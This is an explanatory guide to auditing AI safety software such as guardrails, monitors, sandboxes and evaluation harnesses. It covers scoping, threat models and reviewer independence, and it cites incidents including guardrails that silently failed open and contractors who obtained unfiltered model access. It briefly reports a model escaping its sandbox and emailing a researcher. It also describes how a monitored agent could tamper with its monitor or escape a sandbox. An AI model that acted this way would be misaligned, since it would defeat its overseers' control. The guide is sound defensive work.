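# Security audits, load tests and external engineering review of AI safety software before deployment

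## What AI safety software is and how outsiders can check it

AI safety software is code meant to prevent, detect or measure harmful behaviour by an AI system. It is separate from the AI model, the trained network that produces text or chooses actions. For example, a program that reads each request before the model does and blocks dangerous ones is safety software, while a model's trained refusal of such requests is part of the model. In most respects these programs are ordinary software. Engineers write them in common programming languages, connect them to databases and networks, and make the usual mistakes, so most of the methods outside specialists use to check other software also work on them.

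### Four kinds of safety software

A guardrail is a filter that checks what goes into or comes out of a model and can block it. Slack runs guardrails around the AI features of its workplace chat service. If someone asks the assistant to name their most unproductive colleague, it replies that it cannot answer. Many guardrails rely on a classifier, a smaller model that sorts text. The classifier in IBM's *AI guardrails to filter content* splits inputs and outputs into sentences and scores how likely they are to contain inappropriate content. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026) describes a guardrail fault that let Microsoft's assistant summarise emails labelled confidential even though rules against data loss were active. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*, the assistant read Sent and Draft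 messages but apparently not those in the Inbox. A tester who tried the rule only on an Inbox message would probably have missed the fault.

A monitor is software that reads an AI agent's actions or reasoning and raises an alert when it finds a problem. An agent is a model that can use tools to run commands or send messages. If a company lets a coding agent change its software overnight, a monitor can search the log for deleted backups or copied passwords. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the AI developer Anthropic extended its offline monitoring to most internal use of its frontier agents after a run of incidents. A broken monitor raises no alerts, which looks the same as a night without problems. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) records a monitoring script that did not work for seven days because a text-processing tool crashed on malformed characters.

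A sandbox is a restricted computing environment meant to keep an AI agent's actions from affecting other systems. If a chatbot writes code to draw a chart, it can run the code in a sandbox, where a bug cannot delete the user's files. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), distinguishes between restrictions on the tools a model may use, on its access to the host machine and on its access to the network. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) mentions a sandbox failure in which an Anthropic model escaped and emailed a researcher.

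An evaluation harness is a program that runs a model on test tasks and scores the results. A company choosing between two chatbots might use one to ask both the same 500 customer questions. AISI's harness, Inspect, also runs tests of dangerous capabilities. A faulty harness produces a wrong score, and someone may then release a model because of that score. Wu found a related fault in a set of automatic checks, 67 of which had been running empty strings for months and so had tested nothing.

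### Why failures stay hidden

Users complain when a filter blocks too much. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) reports that after an update to Google's Gemini app, users protested on Google's forums that it refused harmless creative writing, and the app's store rating fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars. The site names no author and exists to document AI's faults, so its account of the cause deserves caution. The article also cites testers who argued that the same filters missed explicit images. Users who receive an image that the filter should have blocked have little reason to report it.

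Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed a much larger silent failure. According to The Next Web, the company had classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where outside contractors converse with models and rate their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so reviewers received no record of suspicious traffic.

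To find out what had passed through, Anthropic later ran another of its models over every human turn from the period. That model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which people play the attacker to test a system. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, but it now considers similar gaps more likely than it did before. This reassurance depends on how well the model searched, since staff read only a small part of what it flagged.

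A search after the fact can also leave outsiders unsatisfied. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 runs, but the office of US Representative Casar still asked, in a letter about three security incidents, whether the company could affirm that there had been no others.

Wu reports a wider sample of silent failures, from a personal-assistant agent system that Wu designed and operates. Over eight weeks, the system had 22 incidents in which something was failing while every automatic indicator stayed green. These failures went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days. The system had 4,286 unit tests (small automatic checks on pieces of code), but a person found about 70% of the silent failures by noticing something odd in the output. The percentage is only a rough guide, because it comes from one system and Wu classified the incidents with an AI assistant and no independent annotators. Silent failures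 may be harder to catch in a guardrail, because often nobody reads what it lets through.

Safety software also tends to have access that other software doesn't. A monitor may read every conversation in a company, including confidential ones. A harness may hold API keys, the passwords that programs use, for powerful models with their filters off. The Next Web reports that a few contractors exploited a flaw on the same Anthropic platforms to obtain such a key and used models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of them, it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the classifiers that block biological content.

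The attacker could also be the AI agent being tested. Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it, and AISI is considering whether an agent might try to reach Inspect's code from inside. The sandbox's output returns to Inspect across a trust boundary, which is a point where data or commands pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one.

### Security and effectiveness

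People often take an answer about the software's security and reliability (whether someone can attack or break it) as an answer about its effectiveness (whether it does its safety job), or the reverse.

Even an accurate classifier gives no protection if it isn't running or if requests bypass it. AI in Testing Daily's *Testing External AI Guardrails End-to-End* (2026), the notes to a podcast on software testing, warns that a background task may call the model directly and skip the guardrail unless someone has forbidden direct calls. When Anthropic's classifiers were not running, no measurement of their accuracy would have revealed the problem.

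Safety software can also give wrong results without having a security flaw. Perspective API, a service that scores comments for toxicity, was significantly more likely to rate a text as toxic if it was in German, according to a study cited by BlueDot, an organisation that teaches AI safety. No attacker was involved and the program ran as built, so a security auditor could examine every line of such a service and find nothing to report.

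The two questions overlap when a user rewords a harmful request until the classifier misses it. This is an attack, but it belongs mainly under effectiveness because the remedy is usually a better classifier rather than a repair to the surrounding code.

Passing ordinary software tests is also only weak evidence that code is secure. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 runs in which AI agents repaired code, and confirmed 170 "silent failures", about one run in six, where the code passed its tests but was still insecure. The tasks came from two collections centred on security, so the rate is a poor guide to software in general.

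### The checks an outsider can make

The standard vocabulary comes from a guide that Souppaya and Scarfone (2008) co-wrote for NIST, the US standards institute. It divides assessment into testing (running the software and comparing the results with what should happen), examination (studying code, settings and documents) and interviewing. The checks below combine these methods in different proportions.

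In a security audit, specialists spend a limited time examining code and configuration for ways an attacker could misuse them. They can identify particular weaknesses and judge how serious they look, but they can't establish that no others exist. Auditors usually measure effort in person-weeks, each equal to one reviewer working for one week. Many return for a fix review, in which they check that the developer repaired the reported problems.

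Trail of Bits' *Hugging Face Gradio* (2024) is an example of what a security audit produces. In four weeks of effort on Gradio, a library for building web pages around AI models, the security firm found 27 issues and rated eight of them high severity. The less severe issues included secrets stored in a code repository and a setting that should have turned monitoring off but left it on. The auditors rated the monitoring fault low, which is reasonable for a web library. A faulty switch can matter much more in safety software, as Anthropic's eleven months show, and the guardrail package itself may contain one.

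A penetration test is a simulated attack on a running system. It can prove that a way in exists, and it often shows how several small weaknesses combine into a large one. It can also find problems that reading the code would miss. The NIST guide notes that techniques based on source code cannot detect defects in the interfaces between components, or problems that arise when someone configures the program at installation. A failed attack shows only that these testers did not get in during the time they had.

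A load test measures how software behaves as the rate of requests rises to and beyond the expected peak. It shows how many requests a guardrail can handle, how long each one waits, and what happens to those it cannot check in time. When a check breaks or times out, a guardrail that fails open lets the request through, while one that fails closed blocks it. AI in Testing Daily recommends that the application stop safely and log the failure, which amounts to failing closed.

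In an engineering review, engineers who did not build the system examine its design, how it handles failures and how it is operated. They can check whether the builders planned for foreseeable breakdowns and whether alerts reach someone who can act on them. The longest-lived failures Wu describes were between components, where no test ran, and a reviewer who follows a request from end to end has a fair chance of finding faults there. But a review based on diagrams and interviews may describe the system its builders intended rather than the one that is running.

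In certification, an accredited body confirms that an organisation or product meets a written standard. A certificate shows that the required practices were in place, within its scope, at the time of the assessment. Anthropic lists accredited certifications among its safety measures, as independent validation of its risk framework. Such a certificate covers how a company manages risk but does not show whether a given filter works.

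The broadest check is an assessment of the whole AI developer. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts with deep access to non-public information check whether a company's safety claims are true and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Each audit would provide one of four levels of assurance. They warn against judging a component in isolation and assuming the result applies to the whole. However, an assessor of an entire company can give little time to any one program.

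In practice, outside reviews of developers are often narrower. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, on the automation of research. The classifier gap was open at the time but was outside the scope of that section. Anthropic has since acknowledged that no part of the report considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk.

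Measuring how many harmful requests a filter catches takes a detection test, which runs the filter on examples whose correct answers are already known. Security audits, load tests and engineering reviews don't usually measure this. A useful supplement is shadow mode, in which the tool runs on real traffic and records its decisions without acting on them.

| Check | Question answered | Evidence produced | Left unanswered |
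|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit | What weaknesses can specialists find in the code and settings? | List of findings with severity ratings; later a fix review | Whether other weaknesses remain; whether the tool detects harm |
| Penetration test | Can a skilled attacker get in or get round it? | Record of attacks that worked and the steps taken | Whether an attacker with more time or other methods would succeed |
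| Load test | What happens at and beyond peak traffic? | Delay, error rate and number of unchecked requests at each traffic level | Whether the decisions are correct; how it withstands attack |
| Engineering review | Does the design cope with breakdowns, and can staff run it? | Written critique of design, failure handling and alerts | Whether the running system matches the design |
| Certification | Does the organisation or product meet a written standard? | Certificate with a stated scope and date | Whether a particular tool works; anything outside the standard |
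| Assessment of a whole developer | Are the company's safety claims true and its practices adequate? | Report with conclusions and a level of assurance | Detailed flaws in individual programs |

The NIST guide advises combining techniques, because no single one gives a complete picture. Their results also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues caution that an auditor's accurate conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks, as models, surrounding software and users change.

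### From prototype to production

A prototype is software written to show that an idea works, without the engineering needed for continuous use by others. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model can spot misbehaviour by an agent. She writes a 150-line script that reads 500 agent transcripts from a file, sends each to a model using her own API key, and prints "suspicious" or "fine". If no reply arrives, the script prints "fine" and moves on, because she would lose an afternoon if it crashed halfway through. She reads all the output herself. The script is good enough for her purpose, and an outside review of it would waste money.

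Then other teams ask for it, and a colleague makes it available at an internal web address so that it receives their agents' transcripts in real time. The code has barely changed, but it now runs under very different conditions. The transcripts come from agents she does not supervise, and they may contain text that the monitoring model will treat as instructions. Her key is stored on a shared machine. When the model answers late at busy hours, the line of code that saved her an afternoon records each late answer as "fine", so the monitor fails open. Nobody reads all the output any more, and nobody else knows how to restart the monitor when she is on holiday.

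Production software is software that other people rely on continuously. To turn the script into production software, somebody has to give the service its own credentials with narrow permissions, treat every transcript as hostile, decide what happens when the model does not answer, measure how much traffic the service can handle, and make sure an alert reaches a named person when the service stops. None of this work makes the underlying method better at spotting misbehaviour, which is partly why researchers don't do it.

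Wu gives an example of what can happen when this work is missing. One component looked for a configuration file in three places, but the installation process had put it in a fourth. The component fell back to an unfiltered mode and ran that way for five days. It logged the problem, but nobody read the log, and the tests kept passing because their sample files were where the programmer had assumed the real one would be.

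Some organisations deliberately release their internal tools for others to use. AISI uses its sandboxing toolkit internally and has published it with documentation and a protocol for choosing how much isolation an evaluation needs. It has since helped METR, Apollo Research and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation adopt the sandboxes for their own evaluations, so a defect in the shared code could now affect results at all four organisations.

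## Setting the scope of a review

A scope is the written agreement on what the reviewers will examine, in which version, with what access and for how long. The findings apply only to what the scope covers. If a company wants to know whether users can get past its guardrail but hires auditors only to read the filter's code, the audit may find flaws in the code, but the auditors won't have tested whether the guardrail stops people who try to get past it.

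The company usually writes the first draft of the scope. It helps to start with what needs protecting, then cover who might attack it and where the trust boundaries lie, and list components last. A team that starts with the components is likely to list the code it wrote and forget the login service it shares with other departments.

### A guardrail service as an example

Suppose a company runs a public chatbot for its customers, with a guardrail service in front of it. The service handles 1,000,000 requests a day. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the average is about 11.6 requests a second, with more at busy hours. The service has six parts:

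- The gateway receives each user's message, gets a verdict on it, and then passes it to the chatbot or blocks it.
- The filter model is a classifier, bought from an outside supplier, that scores each message for harm.
- The rule files set the score above which the gateway blocks a message. They also list phrases it always blocks and customer accounts it never filters.
- The logs record every message and the decision on it.
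- The update channel carries new code, rule files and filter models to the servers.
- The administrator panel is a web page where staff edit the rules, read logged messages and, in an emergency, switch the filter off.

The company has money for six person-weeks of security audit. It has budgeted separately for the detection test, the load test and the engineering review.

### What to protect, and from whom

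Security firms usually review software for confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) looked for these three kinds of flaw in safetensors, a library for storing the weights of AI models. A review of safety software also needs to cover whether the check actually takes place. The company might list its requirements like this: no message reaches the chatbot without a verdict; only authorised staff can change the rules or switch off the filter; logged messages stay private; and a missing verdict shows up in the logs. A reviewer can try to prove each statement false.

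Meta set out its goals in a similar way for WhatsApp Private Processing, which uses AI to summarise chats on Meta's servers without letting Meta read them. One goal was that any attempt to weaken confidentiality must either make the system fail closed or become publicly discoverable. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), which became public in April 2026, turned such goals into questions for the audit. One question was whether Meta could route specific users to particular hardware, which is much easier to investigate than whether the system is "secure".

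The next list covers the attackers and the access each one starts with. An outside user of the example service can send any message and can automate thousands of them. This user may want an answer that the filter would block, or may flood the filter, hoping that the gateway fails open.

A malicious supplier starts with more access, because the company installs the supplier's filter model on its own servers. The supplier, or someone who has broken into its systems, could train the model to score messages containing a secret phrase as harmless. The model file might also contain malicious code. Hess and colleagues found that WhatsApp's servers stored and loaded models as pickle files, which are Python files that can run code when a program opens them.

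Insiders can do the most damage with the least skill. In the example, an employee with access to the panel can exempt an account from filtering in a few seconds, and may do it for a good reason and then forget about it. Hess and colleagues included engineers with lasting physical access to the machines in their threat model (the written account of who might attack and how), but they state that they did not attempt to demonstrate physical tampering. A threat model can therefore include an attacker whose methods the reviewers never tried, so a reader also needs to check the coverage pages.

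A scope can also name an attacker whom the system will not stop. The security firm NCC Group reviewed Google's Private AI Compute, which processes data from people's phones on Google's servers. The system is designed to stop a rogue administrator, but Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, concluded that Google as a whole could still expose users' data if it decided to, and that this was unavoidable because Google builds the hardware.

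The last attacker is the AI agent that the software is supposed to watch or confine. A chatbot that only writes text has few ways to interfere with a guardrail, but one that can issue refunds or run code holds credentials and has network access behind the gateway, so it belongs on the list of attackers. When the software is a monitor or a sandbox, the agent is the main attacker. The scope should then cover whether the agent can change the monitor's settings, write text that the monitor will follow as an instruction, or reach a machine that has the internet access it lacks. In *AI Security*, the consultancy SRLabs adds the channels that agents open to each other, which can remain open after staff revoke the agents' credentials and rebuild the host.

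### Drawing the trust boundaries

Trail of Bits (2025) describes a method that works well for this step. Its engineers work with the client to identify the components in scope, then place a trust boundary wherever a security control governs, or should govern, a connection between two of them. Suppose the example's filter servers accept a new rule file from any machine on the company network. A diagram of existing controls would show nothing there because no control exists, but it is one of the places that most needs a boundary.

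Components inside the same boundaries form a trust zone. *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), also by Trail of Bits, describes the next steps, in which engineers trace how data moves between zones and write a realistic scenario of how someone could abuse each crossing.

The guardrail service has at least five crossings. Messages come in from the internet to the gateway. Verdicts come back to the gateway from a model that has just read hostile text. Files from the supplier enter the update channel, which writes to the servers. Staff commands pass through the panel to the rule files. The fifth crossing is easy to miss. Users' messages go into the logs, and the panel later displays them in an administrator's browser. If the panel displays a message as web code rather than plain text, a user could send a script that runs in that browser and switches the filter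 off.

One story for the update channel could be that someone steals a developer's laptop and publishes a rule file that raises the blocking score so high that nothing reaches it. The servers keep returning verdicts, but every verdict is "allow". Reviewers can test this story by asking who may publish a rule file, whether a second person must approve it, and whether anyone would notice that blocking had stopped.

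At WhatsApp, the design review that produced the threat model took two of the twelve engineer-weeks. A client can save some of that time by giving the reviewers its own draft threat model, as long as they are free to add attackers and boundaries.

### The scope statement

Once the company has settled on the attackers and boundaries, it can list what the review will cover and exclude. In the example, the review covers all six parts of the service. It excludes the chatbot's own model, the cloud provider's hardware and the supplier's training process. It also excludes the filter's accuracy, which the detection test will measure.

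The threat model should still treat an excluded component as a possible source of trouble. Hess and colleagues did not look for threats to the app stores or the chip makers, but they did consider how a problem at one of them would affect the parts in scope. The company in the example can likewise exclude the cloud provider's login service and still have the reviewers ask what an attacker could do after getting past it.

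The statement then specifies the exact version to be reviewed. For code, this is normally a commit, a saved state of the repository with its own identifier. Dahlgren and colleagues give the repository and full commit identifier for the version of safetensors they examined, so anyone can retrieve the same code years later. A commit is not enough for a guardrail, because the blocking score, the exempt accounts and the filter model may all be stored outside the repository. The scope should include the settings and rule files exported from the production servers on a stated date, and identify the model file by its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does.

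The scope should also name the environment tested. NCC Group's *Public Report* on Google's Confidential Space, a cloud service for isolating sensitive programs, states that the consultants tested a production environment with some pre-production features switched on. With that detail, a reader can ask whether those features later shipped in the same form.

Access determines how much reviewers can confirm for themselves. Hess and colleagues had the source code, the documentation and the deployed machines. NCC Group had less access at Google. Its consultants wanted to check that crashing programs did not save users' data to disk, but they did not have permission to view the internal systems involved, so Google crashed the programs itself and showed them the result over a shared screen. Anderson and colleagues also had to accept Google's documentation that only three programs handle raw user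 data. They report both limits, and readers should give those two conclusions less weight than conclusions based on code the consultants read. SRLabs tests first as an ordinary user, then with the prompts and tool connections disclosed, and finally with access to the architecture and code. This order suits a guardrail because it shows what an outsider can achieve before the reviewers learn how the system works.

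Published reports differ a good deal in how exactly they state all this.

| Review | Target and version | Effort | Exclusions and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dahlgren and colleagues, safetensors | One repository at a named commit | 2 person-weeks | No itemised exclusions on the coverage page; a general warning that the findings are not comprehensive |
| Hess and colleagues, WhatsApp Private Processing | Six groups of apps, libraries and infrastructure; no commit in the list of targets | 12 engineer-weeks, plus 5 engineer-days of fix review | Physical attacks, third-party software, proposed extensions, full analysis of the open-source software that runs the models |
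| Anderson and colleagues, Private AI Compute | The whole architecture, then selected components; a commit for the open-source library | 100 person-days, 15 of them on the public report | Phone apps, one hardware platform, the internals of one encryption protocol |

The coverage pages show how the reviewers spent their time. For Trail of Bits' audit of safetensors, two consultants ran automated analysis tools, studied the existing tests, read the code by hand for data validation and memory errors, and wrote tests to check that saving and reloading a file returned the same data. A reader can use this description to judge whether two weeks was enough, which they couldn't do if they knew only that the audit took place.

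In both of the larger systems, the exclusions affect a guardrail. WhatsApp's "output guard" is a model that checks the quality of each summary. The guard's server was in scope, but the reviewers did not fully analyse the open-source software underlying the model. In Google's system, "AI safety modules" check that responses comply with company policy and contain no copyrighted material. The architecture review covered these modules, but it had only 21 person-days for the entire system, and the modules are not on the list of components that later received a detailed review. A reader who sees them named in the scope might easily assume that someone had read their code.

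Most reviews end when the paid time runs out, but a scope should also list events that stop the work earlier. In the example, the reviewers should stop and phone a named person if they come across real customers' messages, if their tests disturb the live service, or if they find signs that someone else has already broken in. They should do the same if they find a flaw that lets any user switch off the filter, because the repair shouldn't wait for the draft report. Each line of attack also needs an end point. SRLabs pursues an attack on a model until it causes a real action, because it doesn't consider odd output alone a vulnerability. For the guardrail, the end point could be a test message that reaches the chatbot without a verdict.

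The last part of the scope to settle is the deliverables. The basic set is a report with severity ratings, a meeting to go through it, and a fix review. Trail of Bits advertises extras for AI systems, such as analysis rules written for the client's code and attack tests that the client's staff can keep running. Those tests would be especially useful for a guardrail whose rules change every week. SRLabs also tells clients what it ruled out, which is worth asking for because an empty findings list could mean either that the reviewers tested a part and found it sound or that they never reached it.

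The schedule should leave time for repairs. The safetensors review took five days, but seven weeks passed between the kickoff call on 15 March 2023 and the final report on 3 May, with a review of the fixes in late April. A company that books its audit for the week before launch leaves too little time for fixes, so it has in effect decided to launch regardless of the findings.

### Dividing six person-weeks

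The company in the example has thirty working days to review six parts. It is better to divide the days based on how much harm someone could do by controlling each part, and how much of the part is custom code that no outsider has read. Dividing them by lines of code would favour the longest parts.

| Part | Person-weeks | Reason for the share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 2 | Every message passes through it, it handles hostile text, and it decides what happens when a verdict is late. The company wrote all of it. |
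| Update channel | 1.5 | Anyone who controls it can replace all the other parts. |
| Administrator panel | 1 | It is a small web application, but it can switch the filter off and display private messages. |
| Rule files | 0.5 | They are short. The main risk is that the servers accept a damaged or unauthorised file. |
| Logs | 0.5 | They hold customers' messages and are the only record of a missing verdict. |
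| Filter model | 0.5 | Reviewers check where the file comes from and how the servers load it. Its accuracy belongs to the detection test. |

Two days of the time set aside for the gateway go to correcting the company's draft threat model, because most of the boundaries meet at the gateway. The fix review needs time beyond the six weeks. Meta bought its fix review in addition to the original twelve weeks, and fitting one into the six would leave most of a week less for the rest of the review.

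SRLabs' experience supports spending only half a week on the part that recognises harm. The firm tests configuration and identity before the model, because in the AI systems it has examined the easiest way in was something ordinary, such as a debugging page left on or an account with too many privileges. In the case it published, the path ran from a debugging mode to administrator credentials and then to the assistant's identity tokens, and did not involve the model. SRLabs cautions that this is one case and does not show how common such paths are. It also declines work that is mainly about content safety, so the problems it sees are probably skewed towards ordinary ones.

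If the supplier were little known and delivered the model as a pickle file, the model should instead get a full week, probably by taking time from the panel. If the company could afford only two weeks of review, it would do better to drop whole parts and say so in the scope than to give each part a day or two so that it could claim everything had been in scope.

### Common scoping mistakes

The most common advice in the published audits is about the gap between code and deployment. WhatsApp's phone app checks a fingerprint of the server's software before it sends any messages. In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), Trail of Bits explains that the servers loaded a configuration file after the system took this fingerprint. An insider could have added a setting that loaded malicious code, and the fingerprint would still have matched. Meta fixed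 the flaw before launch. Reviewers who examined only the fingerprinted software could well have missed it.

The 2024 Gradio audit avoided a similar mistake. *Auditing Gradio 5, Hugging Face's ML GUI framework* reports that the auditors treated the library and the hosted service for sharing demos as two separate tasks, and that a misconfigured web server in the hosted service gave them full control of a machine. This misconfiguration would have exposed users even if the library had been flawless. The guardrail company would make the equivalent mistake if it sent the auditors a repository with a blocking score of 0.80 while its servers ran with 0.98.

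Teams also leave out shared services, often because another department owns them. SRLabs points out that an evaluation sandbox with no internet access may still reach an internal package registry, where the company stores software components, and that the registry does have internet access. Reviewers who examined only the sandbox would conclude that it was completely isolated. At Google, all the servers in Private AI Compute rely on Borg Prime, a company-wide system that runs tasks and attests to each server's software. Anderson and colleagues explain this dependence clearly but did not review Borg Prime in detail.

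The update channel is the most important shared service for a guardrail because an update can invalidate the audit's findings the day after the audit ends. Hess and colleagues included Meta's build and release system in their threat model, along with a scenario in which engineers deploy an image containing malicious code. Reviewers can catch omissions by starting at the chatbot and tracing back every route by which a message can reach it, including test accounts and overnight jobs. Anthropic's unfiltered contractor platforms were one such route.

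Finally, the reviewers may test a version that never ships. NCC Group (2025) based its own review of WhatsApp's message summaries on the latest code at the start of the work and did its live testing in development environments. This is a normal way to get a stable target, but the review doesn't cover any later changes. Hess and colleagues examined the system during active development and recommended another review of the checks on its graphics processors once Meta had finished them. They suggested follow-up reviews could be narrower. Google's system appears to have had a narrower follow-up, as Trail of Bits' *SafeTensors* (2023) page links to a September 2026 audit of secure server-side memory in Private AI Compute, a component the 2025 scope does not list.

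In the example, the company can freeze a release candidate before the audit starts and allow only fixes after that. On launch day, an engineer compares the hashes of the code, rule files and filter model on the servers with those in the final report. If they differ, the company gives the reviewers a list of the changes and pays for the extra day or two needed to read them. A fix review covers these changes only if the scope includes them.

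## Choosing reviewers and agreeing access, independence and publication

The company with the guardrail knows what it wants reviewed and has six person-weeks for the work, but it still has to choose a reviewer and agree on terms. Suppose the reviewer discovers in the fifth week, ten days before launch, that the guardrail lets messages through when its verdicts are late. Who pays the reviewer, who chose the scope, who decides on publication, and whether the reviewer hopes for more work from the company may all affect how plainly the report describes the problem. A reviewer is independent to the extent that these factors give them no reason to soften a finding.

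### Four kinds of reviewer

A separate internal team costs least and can start soonest. It already has access to the code and production logs, and will still be there after launch. But it tends to share the builders' assumptions and answers to the same senior managers. Brundage and colleagues warn of groupthink, and of pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date. An internal team is a reasonable choice for a load test, where the results are hard to dispute, but its assessment alone shouldn't persuade customers that the guardrail is sound.

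A paid security firm brings specialists who have seen the same mistakes in other companies' code, but the client normally pays the fee, drafts the scope and decides who sees the report. How much this matters depends on why the client wants the audit. A client that wants to find its own bugs wastes its money on a lenient audit. If it wants a report to show customers, leniency benefits both the client and a firm hoping to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose financial relationships, that people wait before moving between auditors and developers, and that standard terms of engagement stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

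Non-profit evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research specialise in how AI models and agents misbehave, and this expertise is especially useful for reviewing a monitor or a sandbox. Some take no fee, but they still depend on the developer for access, and the developer can attach conditions. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published results, as METR stated at the top of its post. Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that compares AI developers, recorded an arrangement in which evaluators could publish after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted their work, while the company supplied its own summary of their main findings. Anyone relying on such a summary should look for the evaluator's own version.

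Government bodies do not depend on the developer for a fee. Brundage and colleagues credit pre-release testing by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with identifying safety problems that developers then fixed. However, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with both bodies as voluntary, so a government tester may also have to stay on good terms with the developer. The company in the example is unlikely to get a government review because these institutes concentrate on the most capable models.

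The usual arrangements are as follows, though a contract can change most of them.

| Reviewer | Who pays | Who picks the scope | Who may publish | What a harsh report could cost the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | The company | The company's managers | The company | Standing with those managers |
| Paid security firm | The company | The company, often with the firm's advice | The company, unless the contract gives the firm a right to publish | The next contract |
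| Non-profit evaluator | Donors, the company or both | Both sides, by negotiation | The evaluator, often after a company review | Future access |
| Government body | Taxpayers | The body, within what the company agrees to show | The body, within its agreement and secrecy rules | The company's voluntary cooperation |

The company can also combine reviewers. Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, distinguishes between confirmatory assessments, which check a developer's testing methods and whether its conclusions follow, and robustness assessments, which apply independent methods. In the example, the internal team could run the load test and pay an outsider for two days to check that the simulated traffic resembled real traffic. This is cheap, but an outsider who only checks existing tests may miss what they left out. The Forum's approach lets developers choose when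 to bring in assessors and how deep they go, whereas Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures and adjust the scope when problems emerge. The second approach is safer for a guardrail, because a fault in the gateway may lead to a login service outside the original scope.

### Matching independence to the stakes

IEC 61508 is the international standard for the functional safety of electronic and programmable systems, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant. It gives each safety function an integrity level from 1 to 4, where 4 is the most reliable, and requires the assessor to be more independent as the level rises. Level 1 requires an independent person, meaning someone who took no part in the work and has no direct responsibility for it. Level 2 requires an independent person or department, and level 3 an independent department or organisation. At these two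 levels, the more independent option is appropriate where the design is new or complex, or where the team has little experience with similar designs. Level 4 requires an independent organisation, with separate management and resources.

The guardrail in the example has no integrity level, but its owner can use the same reasoning. If the chatbot answers questions about deliveries and a missed message leads to a rude reply, engineers from another department can review the filter. If the filter is the main barrier between the public and instructions for making a weapon, the company should hire an outside organisation to review it. Most AI safety software is also new and unfamiliar to its builders, which is a reason to choose the more independent reviewer when in doubt.

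Reviewers from an outside organisation can still have conflicts of interest. Manufacturers commonly pay the firms that assess their products against the standard, so the buyer of a guardrail review has to settle payment and publication terms separately.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade an audit by how much the auditors verify and how much they take on trust. The levels are meant for audits of whole AI developers. The durations below come from *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, a short summary of their paper.

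| Level | Access and effort | What an outsider can conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks, with limited non-public information | A particular system has the properties the auditors tested, provided the company's information is correct | The best of current practice, and the recommended baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Months, with more internal information, including staff interviews | The auditors had a fair chance of finding negligence, gaps between policy and practice, and cherry-picked results | The near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
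| AAL-3 | Years, with nearly all internal information | The auditors checked most claims directly, though they cannot rule out deliberate deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Continuous auditing over years, with full access | The company is not deceiving the auditors about anything significant | Not yet feasible |

A buyer can apply the same scale to a single claim, such as the guardrail company's claim that no message reaches the chatbot without a verdict. At AAL-1, reviewers could test a copy of the service but would have to accept the company's word that production has the same settings. At AAL-2, they could question the engineers on call and compare the production logs with the written policy. At AAL-3, they would follow the service through its updates and incidents, with access to almost everything. At AAL-4, they would also need evidence that nobody had prepared the logs specially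 for them. Six person-weeks is enough for the lower end of this scale at most, so the report should list what the reviewers took on trust.

Such audits cost more at each level, and a careful developer that pays for one may lose ground to rivals that don't. Brundage and colleagues accept both drawbacks, but they expect automation to reduce some of the cost and want the effort to go where it is most needed. They also argue that a single credible audit saves many customers from each having to evaluate the system, and gives insurers the data they need to offer cover. Most of these benefits go to customers and insurers, so the argument will persuade a developer mainly when they insist on an audit.

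AI companies also fear that evaluators working on their premises could take proprietary information to rivals, according to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Brundage and colleagues say companies already show secrets to financial auditors, penetration testers and potential buyers. They suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. AI tools could summarise material too sensitive to share, and the board could receive the full report while the public gets a redacted one. These measures protect secrets, but each makes the result harder for outsiders to check.

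There may also be too few qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose letting auditors form consortia or subcontract where they lack expertise, creating an accreditation programme, and setting up a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the US board that supervises the auditors of listed companies. They acknowledge that rapid growth could reduce quality. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* adds that Averi, the organisation Brundage founded to promote such audits, does not plan to perform any, which leaves open who will perform and pay for them. Some of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already assess AI developers and could gain from the demand. This is a reason to ask for evidence that the proposal works, and recent pilots at OpenAI provide some.

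### The review of OpenAI's agent monitoring

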